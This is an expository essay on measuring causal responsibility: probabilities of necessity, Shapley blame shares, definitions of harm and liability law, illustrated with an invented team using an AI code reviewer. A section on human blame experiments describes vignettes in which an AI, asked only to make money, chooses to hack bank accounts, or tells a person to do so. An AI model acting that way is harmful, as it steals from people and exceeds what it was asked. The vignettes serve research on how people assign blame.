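Repeated decisions give some evidence about the role of luck. Suppose the software team mixes the same 100 old changes into its engineers' work twice, several months apart and without advice, and the engineers make 30 bad decisions each time. If lasting features of the change and the engineer determine the decision, the engineers will get the same 30 changes wrong both times. If every decision independently has a 30% chance of being bad, they will get only about 9 changes wrong both times. An overlap of 20 would suggest that some changes are reliably harder than others but that engineers are also inconsistent.

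The team could estimate PN by having each engineer review the same old change once with wrong advice and once without it, in random order. If 60 decisions go badly with the advice and 24 of those changes also go badly without it, PN is 36 out of 60, or 60%. Medical researchers use a similar method, the repeated cross-over trial, in which patients switch between treatments several times. It works best for chronic conditions that return to the same state between treatments. The method suits engineers less well, because an engineer who remembers the change from the first review isn't deciding afresh in the second.

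This 60% holds fixed only what stays the same between the two sessions, such as the code and the engineer's experience. Tiredness or a distracting message on the first morning counts as luck. A determinist can reply that such details determined what happened, so anyone asking about that morning should hold them fixed too. No record of outcomes can refute this, because the determinist theory and the chance theory allow the same tables of outcomes. The question is easier to answer for a language model, because its developers know where the random draws enter and can store them.

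### Assumptions with an adjustable setting

Watson and Beckers offer two further assumptions, each with a number the analyst must choose. Their *margin condition* requires all chances to be at least ε away from 0 and 1. With a margin of 10 percentage points on the chances of a bad decision, PN for the wrong-advice cases lies between 60% and 87%. With a margin of 30 points, it is exactly 70%, because the average risk without the advice is 30%, and if no situation can have a lower risk than the average, every situation must have a risk of 30%.

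The trial results are compatible with any margin from 0 to 30 points, so the analyst can't use them to decide which range to believe. If hidden details determined every decision and wrong advice never prevented a bad one, the true PN would be 50%, which is outside both ranges.

In a test on records of 48,842 adults, Watson and Beckers estimated how far a university degree was responsible for a high income, after hiding whether each person was over 45. With the correct margin, about 12 points, the width of the range for PN fell from 0.34 to 0.07. The records would also have allowed a margin of almost 16 points. Watson and Beckers call even 12 points optimistic, because a fuller description of people's backgrounds would push the chances closer to 0 or 1.

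The other assumption, *soft exogeneity*, limits how much people's situations affect whether they get the advice. In any situation, the chance of getting it can differ from the average by at most δ. In a model that Watson and Beckers fitted to a trial of a job-search programme, using the correct δ narrowed the ranges by about 40%.

Field records can show that a setting is too strict. In the software team's invented field log, engineers consulted the AI on 60% of changes. Of every 1,000 changes, 120 would go badly with the AI's advice, and engineers consulted it on 100 of those, or 83%. So δ must be at least 0.23. The records can't show that 0.23 is enough, because they establish only that *some* model with that setting fits. Watson and Beckers warn that a wrong setting can produce a range that excludes the true value, and suggest reporting how the range changes across many settings.

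### Whether to use these probabilities at all

A. P. Dawid would regard this sensitivity to untestable assumptions as a reason for doubt. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) argues that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or check the assumptions made about them, yet conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He considers counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting what an action will do. Pearl (2000) opens his reply, *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, by remarking that statistics has seen "many well-meaning crusades against threats from metaphysics and other heresy".

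Dawid's argument is strong when a manager is deciding whether to show the AI's advice, because the manager needs the error rates with and without it, and a trial supplies both. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) distinguishes this task from explaining a failure that has already happened, and shows that the explanation also requires the background to be the same in the real world and in the imagined one. That requirement becomes hard to interpret if part of the background is luck.

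Tian and Pearl defend the use of joint counterfactuals by arguing that the law already requires them. A court must find it "more probable than not" that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the defendant's action. To answer the court's question, a statistician must therefore combine probability with a claim about what would have happened to one person.

On another reading, which Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) give for medical malpractice in the United States in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, a high probability of but-for causation isn't enough. A doctor is liable only if the patient was certain to be injured with the treatment and certain to avoid injury without it. Each certainty concerns only one treatment, so a court could establish both without a joint probability. By that standard, error rates of 60% and 30% could never establish that the AI's advice caused a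 bad decision, whereas under Tian and Pearl's standard the finding would depend on the exact value of PN.

### Average effects or individual harm

The same disagreement arises over medical treatment, and most participants in the debate have argued about one invented trial. In that trial, 49% of patients survive with a drug and 21% survive without it. The drug therefore saves 28 more patients per 100 than it kills, but it could kill anywhere from 0 to 21 per 100.

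Mueller and Pearl think patients should know that second number. In their example, a drug relieves pain and has no average effect on survival. If it affects nobody's survival, everyone can take it safely. If it saves as many people as it kills, people with mild pain will avoid it, while those in unbearable pain may accept the risk.

One way to act on this concern is to treat only if

share saved > (1 + λ) × share killed

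where λ expresses how much worse it is to kill a patient than to fail to save one. At λ = 0, this is the ordinary rule of choosing the treatment with the better average result. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, defend the ordinary rule and call the alternative "dangerously misguided". In their discussion they use λ = 2, so the drug must save more than three patients for each one it kills.

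Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, but point out that giving extra weight to individual harm will generally lead to more deaths. In Mueller and Pearl's own example, the drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Since 49 is less than three times 21, the rule with λ = 2 would withhold the drug from all men, and 21 in 100 would survive instead of 49. Sarvet and Stensrud also object that patients almost never learn which type they were, so nobody can check by direct observation whether such a policy has benefited them.

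Mueller and Pearl would respond to the finding about men by looking for a marker, such as a gene, that identifies those whom the drug would kill. If doctors withheld the drug from those men alone, 70% of men would survive. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, show that the data already contain such a marker, which is whether a man would choose the drug. In this example, every man who would avoid the drug would die if he took it, and every man who would choose it would die without it. Letting men choose therefore achieves the 70% survival rate, and researchers need only the average effects within each group to discover this.

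They prove that, in general, trial and field data together imply that a treatment harms somebody exactly when they imply that it does harm on average, either among people who would choose it or among people who wouldn't. The lower bound of 30% on PN for the second software team likewise comes from an average effect among the changes where engineers chose to consult the AI. Someone who rejects joint counterfactuals can still accept that there were 30 extra failures per 100, so the dispute affects only claims that go beyond the lower bound.

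### What the new bounds settle

Dawid and Senn also object that the share of patients a drug kills is nearly always unknown, which would make the rule with λ useless in practice. Watson and Beckers answer that an upper bound on that share can be enough. With λ = 2 and an average gain of 28 points, the rule recommends the drug whenever it kills fewer than 14% of patients, so a doctor only needs to know that the share is below 14%.

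In new, invented field data for the trial with 49% and 21% survival, 70% of patients choose the drug. Of all patients, 28% take it and survive, and 14% avoid it and survive. The table shows how many patients the drug could kill.

| Information used | Share killed | Rule with λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial only | 0 to 21% | undecided |
| Trial and field data | 0 to 16% | undecided |
| Both, with stochastic monotonicity | 0 to 11.5% | treat |
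| Both, with classical monotonicity | 0 | treat |

Sometimes the data are enough without any such assumption. Dawid and Senn had used another set of field data to show that the share killed can remain unknown. Watson and Beckers calculate that the share in those data is at most 12%, so the rule still recommends treatment.

This is a good answer to the practical objection, but Watson and Beckers leave the ethical one aside. Their new example also depends on a generous assumption, stochastic monotonicity, which here means that the drug doesn't lower any patient's chance of survival. A patient worried about harm would want to know whether that is true. The test shows that the assumption is false for Mueller and Pearl's men, because 70% of them survive in the field and only 49% would if all of them took the drug. The data in the new example pass the test, but this doesn't prove that the drug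 is safe for everyone.

Luck also changes the meaning of λ. Suppose patients each have a 50% chance of survival, decided by luck alone, and take a pill that does nothing. By the chance-based theory's definitions, the pill saves 25% of them and kills 25%. Watson and Beckers accept that almost no treatment has zero harm in this sense. They conclude that a λ chosen for fixed outcomes is stricter than intended, and suggest choosing a new λ with the harm from an ineffective treatment as a reference point.

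A software team that gives more weight to the bad decisions an AI reviewer causes than to those it prevents also has to choose a λ. The first invented team's reviewer prevents 140 bad decisions per 1,000 and causes 40. With λ = 2, the team keeps the reviewer because 140 is more than 120. With λ = 3, the reviewer would have to prevent more than 160, so the team drops it, and the team's bad decisions rise from 100 per 1,000 to 200.

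## From cause to responsibility

Suppose the software team knows for certain that a faulty release would not have happened without the AI reviewer's advice. The engineer who made the release may still be to blame, because PN measures the necessity of one contribution at a time, and several contributions to the same failure can each be necessary.

### Two necessary causes, or none

The AI reviewer wrongly recommends releasing a change to the payment code. The team's rules require engineers to run a certain test on every such change, whatever the reviewer recommends, but the engineer skips it and releases the change. The engineer would have held the change without the advice, and would have found the fault by running the test. PN is therefore 100% for both the advice and the skipped test, so neither the AI's vendor nor the engineer can use the other side's mistake as an excuse.

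Now suppose that held changes go to a colleague who can still release them. This colleague thinks the test raises too many false alarms, and would have released the change whatever the AI advised or the test showed. The failure would then have happened without the AI's advice, and also if the engineer had run the test, so PN is zero for both the advice and the skipped test. PN is also zero for the colleague's poor judgement, because the change never reached the colleague, so none of the three faults was necessary for the failure.

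Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, in which one cause acts before another that would have produced the same result. In *overdetermination*, more causes operate at once than the outcome needs. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman expects ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die out. The group is clearly to blame, even though no single fisherman made a difference.

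PN values are therefore not shares of responsibility. Take 100 failures in which the AI's advice was wrong and the engineer skipped the test, with invented figures for what would have prevented them:

| What would have prevented the failure | Failures |
| --- | --- |
| Either removing the advice or running the test | 40 |
| Only removing the advice | 15 |
| Only running the test | 25 |
| Neither change on its own | 20 |

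The probabilities of necessity are 55% for the advice and 65% for the skipped test, for a total of 120%. With two contributions, the total can be anything from 0 to 200%. A manager who read the 55% as the AI's share of responsibility and assigned the remaining 45% to the engineers would understate how often running the test would have helped.

### The match and the oxygen

When two causes are both necessary, the probability of sufficiency can still distinguish them. In Tian and Pearl's example of the fire, PN is 100% for both the struck match and the oxygen, or lower for the match if something else might have lit the fire. If the fire needs both and they occur independently, the PS of the match is the probability that oxygen is present, which is close to one. The PS of the oxygen is the probability that somebody strikes a match, which is close to zero.

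Suppose a failure in the payment code requires both a wrong approval from the AI and a skipped test, the AI wrongly approves 2% of changes, and engineers skip the test on 30%, independently of the approval. The PS of a wrong approval is then 30% and the PS of a skipped test is 2%, so the wrong approval corresponds to the match. On another team, where the AI wrongly approves 10% of changes and engineers skip the test on 1%, the skipped test corresponds to the match.

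PS is therefore higher for the rarer event, which helps explain why this change failed when most don't. It is a poor guide to responsibility, because a team could make a skipped test a background condition, like oxygen in a fire, by skipping it all the time. It also doesn't show which problem to fix, since halving either the wrong approvals or the skipped tests would prevent the same number of failures.

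### Harm through the person and harm by the AI itself

Tian and Pearl warn that PN and PS are too crude for processes with several stages, where the steps between cause and effect matter. *Mediated probabilities of causation* (Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky, 2024) offers a way to separate a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate step. One example is the lawsuit that accused Harvard University of discriminating against Asian American applicants. An applicant's perceived race might have led directly to a rejection, or it might have lowered the subjective personality rating, which led to the rejection. The law might treat these two routes differently.

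An AI that only gives advice works through the person's decision, but an agent such as Amazon's Kiro can also change a system itself. Imagine an agent that recommends which changes to release and also adjusts the servers' settings. After an outage that followed a bad release decision, the team can compare what happened with two alternatives:

- The team doesn't use the agent at all.
- The agent adjusts the settings as before, but the person makes the decision they would have made without it.

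If both alternatives avoid the outage, the agent caused it through the person's decision. If only the first does, the agent caused it directly, because its settings would have brought the service down whatever the person decided. Suppose 60 of 100 such outages would not have happened without the agent, 45 of them through the person's decision and 15 directly. The *probability of indirect causation* is then 45%, and the *probability of direct causation* is 15%. Unlike separate PN values, these two can be added, and their sum, 60%, is the PN for outages that followed a bad decision.

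This split suits organisations that hold engineers responsible for their decisions and somebody else responsible for what an agent may do unsupervised. But the second alternative supposes that the agent is present while the person decides as they would without it, and nobody can run that experiment on a single case. To calculate exact values, Rubinstein and colleagues assume that, among cases with the same recorded features, how the person would decide is unrelated to how the system would respond to each decision. They call this a strong assumption that even a randomised trial can't enforce. Tangled code could easily violate it by making both bad decisions and outages more likely. They also assume monotonicity at each step, so this method too fails if the agent prevents some bad decisions.

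### Dividing blame by contribution

A team that wants shares adding up to a fixed total can use the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The team considers what would happen if everyone involved in a failure corrected their mistakes one at a time, in every possible order. A party's share is the average amount by which its own correction lowers the chance of failure across those orders.

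When the AI's wrong advice and the skipped test were both necessary for the failure, correcting either one first prevents it, and correcting the other then adds nothing. Each party's share of responsibility is therefore one half.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the method to outcomes that depend on chance. Two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, neither brakes, and they crash. Car A would have had an 80% chance of stopping if it had braked, and car B a 40% chance. Either car stopping would have prevented the crash. A's failure to brake raises the risk of a crash from 12% to 60% if B brakes, and from 20% to 100% if B doesn't. A's share of the responsibility is the average of these two increases (48 and 80 percentage points), which is 64 points. B's share, calculated the same way,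 is only 24 points because B was less likely to stop if it braked. The remaining 12 points are assigned to neither car, because there would have been a 12% chance of a crash even if both had braked.

The mathematical argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only method whose shares always add up to the total, that treats equal contributors equally, and that never lowers a party's share when its contributions grow. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares it with blaming each party for the improvement it could have made alone, which is close to what PN measures. Shares assigned that way can add up to more than the total, or to very little when several parties would have had to improve together.

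The example with the lenient colleague shows where the Shapley value goes wrong. To prevent the failure in that example, the colleague would have had to be stricter, and either the AI or the engineer would have had to do better.

| | AI's advice | Skipped test | Lenient colleague |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PN, no colleague involved | 1 | 1 | – |
| Shapley share, no colleague involved | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
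| PN, colleague would have released the change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley share, colleague would have released the change | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The colleague gets two thirds of the blame for a change they never saw, because their correction is the one that prevents the failure in four of the six possible orders. Leaving the colleague out of the calculation doesn't help, because the AI's and the engineer's shares would both fall to zero, since they couldn't have prevented the failure even together.

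Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that a party's Shapley share of the blame can rise when that party performs better and everyone else behaves as before, which rewards worse performance. They propose a method that avoids this but leaves some of the blame unassigned.

### Knowledge and cost

People also judge blame by what somebody knew and how hard it would have been to act differently. Friedenberg and Halpern build on a measure that Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018. For one person and one alternative action, it is

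blameworthiness = (increase in the probability of the bad outcome) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The probabilities are those the person believed, and N sets how much weight the cost gets. If the skipped test takes 20 minutes and N is 200 minutes, the time saved reduces the blame by a tenth. An engineer who believed that skipping the test raised the risk of a faulty release by 2 percentage points then has a blameworthiness of 0.018. If the increase is 20 points according to the AI's record, which the engineer should have read, the blameworthiness is 0.18 when calculated from the record. Friedenberg and Halpern allow the analyst to use the beliefs a person ought to have had, as people do when they blame a drunk driver who thought it was safe to drive.

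They base a group's blameworthiness on how much its members could have achieved by coordinating, and at what cost, then divide it among the members using the Shapley value. The fishermen are very blameworthy if they could easily have agreed on a limit, but hardly blameworthy if they have no common language. In another example, five members of a committee of seven vote against a bill that everyone agrees should pass. Two of the five have the same beliefs about their colleagues, but one could have changed her vote at a quarter of the other's cost. Her blameworthiness is 0.120, compared with 0.073 for the other.

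This is closer to ordinary moral judgement than PN is, but somebody has to choose the beliefs, the costs and N, because the data don't determine them. It is also unclear what an AI reviewer believed or what a better answer would have required of it. The vendor's knowledge of the reviewer's error rate and the cost of lowering it are much easier to establish, so assessing the AI's share of responsibility means assessing the vendor or the company that chose the tool.

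Some philosophers doubt that blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper's comparison with a stew whose flavour comes from the combination, so that no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it. Courts can sometimes avoid the problem through *joint and several liability*, under which the injured party may recover the full amount from any one of the defendants. This rule suits the release in which the advice and the skipped test were both necessary, but the defendant who pays must then try to recover some of the money from the others, so the shares still have to be decided.

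### Errors that the person would have made too

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that the Shapley value may blame whoever contributes most to the work. They prefer to classify each error separately. In their second case study, an AI checks chest X-rays for pneumonia, decides the cases it is confident about, and passes the rest to a doctor. They call an error *avoidable* if the doctor alone would have got the case right, and *inevitable* if the doctor would have got it wrong too.

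| Kind of error | Number | Who is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoidable | 73 | the AI and whoever designed its rule for asking for help |
| Inevitable, decided by the AI | 83 | the AI and whoever designed its rule for asking for help |
| Inevitable, passed to the doctor | 2 | the doctor |

Of the 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, meaning that using the AI caused them. This gives a PN of 46% when the alternative is the doctor working alone. But the AI and its designers are responsible for 156 of the errors, including 83 that the doctor would also have made. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin justify this on the grounds that a responsible AI should always consider whether asking for help might prevent an error. An AI that decides a hard case with unwarranted confidence falls short of that standard, even if help would have made no difference.

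The "doctor" was a second, stronger neural network, ResNet-18, which could be run on any image, so avoidable errors could be counted exactly. The results therefore show how the sorting works, but not how often real doctors would have made the same errors. The AI's opinion may also sway a real doctor. The scheme has no category for this, since it treats any error on a case passed to the doctor as one the doctor would have made alone. In the software team, the engineer makes every decision, so errors made under the AI's influence are the most important category.

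### Two definitions of harm

Responsibility also depends on whether the AI did harm or merely failed to help. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare each outcome with what would have happened under a *default action*. Harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default, averaged over whatever is uncertain. Cases where the person would have been worse off count separately, as benefit. If a good decision is worth 1, a bad one 0, and the default is no advice, then the expected harm of a failure that followed the advice is PN. Before the outcome is known, the expected harm is PNS. Richens and colleagues also prove that the change in average welfare equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm, which for the software team is the prevented share minus the caused share.

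Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have a 20% death rate, but by their definition treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have survived untreated.

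Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that this kind of comparison fails when there is a backup cause. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before he is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. He would have died without the heart attack, so by this comparison it did him no harm. Their own definition uses *actual causation*, which allows the analyst to hold fixed some of what really happened. If we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill Batman, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death.

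Their definition of actual causation also gives a sensible result for the lenient colleague. The colleague never actually released the change. If we hold that fact fixed, the release wouldn't have happened without the AI's advice, or if the engineer had run the test. The advice and the skipped test were therefore both causes, and the colleague's leniency was not. Under PN, nothing counted as a cause, and under the Shapley value, most of the blame fell on the colleague.

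Beckers and colleagues also count an action as harm only if the outcome is worse than a *default utility*, the level of welfare a person could reasonably expect. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where people expect to tip, but not in a country where they don't. Similarly, an AI reviewer that misses a fault harms the team if the vendor promised it would catch such faults, but only fails to help without such a promise.

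The two definitions can give different figures. In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm*, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. If the two treatments' effects are independent, the 16% matches the share of patients who would die after treatment 1 but would have been cured by treatment 2. The 20% matches the share of patients treatment 2 kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway.

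Richens and colleagues' definition is easier to connect to data, because trials and field records can be used to bound PN and PNS. But its verdict depends on which action is taken as the default. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a medicine that sets off a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the definition implies that the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. A defender of the definition could choose no treatment as the default. Beckers and colleagues' definition handles backup causes better, but it needs a detailed model of each event, and people will disagree about the model.

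They show this with a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead, which it would hit within 8 seconds. Its makers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the self-driving car steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. If the only other option was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but spared him something worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. Applying the definition shows that the two sides disagree about which options the car had, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

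### How people assign cause and blame

Juries and managers rarely calculate any of these measures. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how people in Britain and the United States judge such cases. Participants read about money stolen from hacked bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 for how far it caused the loss and how much it was to blame, and estimated how likely the loss would have been without that party. This last estimate roughly measures PN, with a low estimate meaning a high PN.

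When a user asked an AI only to make money and the AI chose to hack the accounts, participants' answers broadly agreed with the probability of necessity (PN). They thought the loss would have been less likely without the AI than without the user, and they rated the AI as more of a cause, giving it 80 and the user 51.

The pattern changed when the user told the AI to hack the accounts. Participants thought the loss was about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, so the two had a similar PN. Yet they rated the user higher than the AI as a cause (82 against 62) and much higher for blame (87 against 47). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people saw the AI as having little autonomy.

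The version closest to an AI advisor reverses the roles. The AI tells a person to hack the accounts, and the person does it. Participants again judged the two about equally necessary and again rated the person higher, 83 against 57 for cause and 87 against 57 for blame. People may therefore blame a user more than an AI advisor even when PN is the same for both. But following an instruction to commit a crime is very different from trusting a mistaken code review, so the gap could be smaller for honest errors.

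Two further results depart from PN more sharply. Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI. Adding a necessary cause does not lower the PN of the others. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack the accounts, the two-part description lowered the user's rating as a cause from 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different. A vendor or a user could therefore influence a verdict by changing how many parts they divide the system into when describing it.

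### More probable than not

If a court reads "more probable than not" as a PN above 50%, a risk ratio above 2 meets that standard, provided that people with and without the advice are comparable. For example, if people make bad decisions on 15% of changes with the AI's advice and 5% without it, PN is at least 67%.

A claimant who can't show a risk ratio above 2 may still be right, because the advice may have prevented failures on some changes while causing them on others. PN can then exceed 50% at a lower ratio. One invented team had failure rates of 15% with the advice and 12% without it, a risk ratio of 1.25, but its results were compatible with a PN of 67%. In Tian and Pearl's drug lawsuit, the trial's risk ratio was 1.14 and PN was 100%. Tian and Pearl therefore call the courts' use of the threshold a conservative reading of the standard.

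A high risk ratio proves little if the people who got the advice aren't comparable to those who didn't. For example, engineers who consult the AI only on their hardest changes might fail on 40% of those and 10% of the rest. The risk ratio would be 4, but the AI may have caused none of the failures.

In the split trial, assuming only that right advice never misleads, PN was between 37.5% and 75%, so it could be above or below 50%. A court can't settle which by taking the midpoint, 56%, because the data fit every value in the range equally well. Whichever side has the burden of proof therefore loses, because the claimant can't show that PN is above 50% and the vendor can't show that it isn't.

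Knowing that the advice was wrong is not quite enough for the claimant to meet the standard. For failures after wrong advice in that trial, the risk ratio is exactly 2, so the lower bound on PN is exactly 50%, before allowing for sampling error. The claimant would also need evidence about the particular failure, such as a note written before the advice appeared that shows the engineer was leaning towards holding the change.

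Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that nobody should receive more blame merely because the facts are incomplete. The principle is inspired by the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. Applied to PN, it would limit the AI vendor's blame to the 37.5% and the engineer's to the lower bound for the engineer's own mistake, even if that left much of the blame unassigned.

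The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on liability for defective products. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers damage to natural persons, takes better account of products with digital features, and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. According to Chambers' legal commentary *Defective by design*, claimants must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive introduces several mechanisms to help consumers, who usually know far less about a product than its manufacturer. With a range such as 37.5% to 75%, any rule that made the producer disprove causation could reverse the result.

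The requirement that the *defect* caused the damage also affects which PN is relevant. It suggests comparing the product with the same product without the defect, whereas the software team compared advice with no advice. If the defect is that the AI gives wrong advice, the alternative is correct advice, and using that comparison raised PN from 40% to 85% for the first invented team. A vendor could then lose a case in which the user would have made the same mistake without the product. But an AI reviewer that is sometimes wrong isn't necessarily defective, so the claimant would have to prove the defect before relying on the higher figure.
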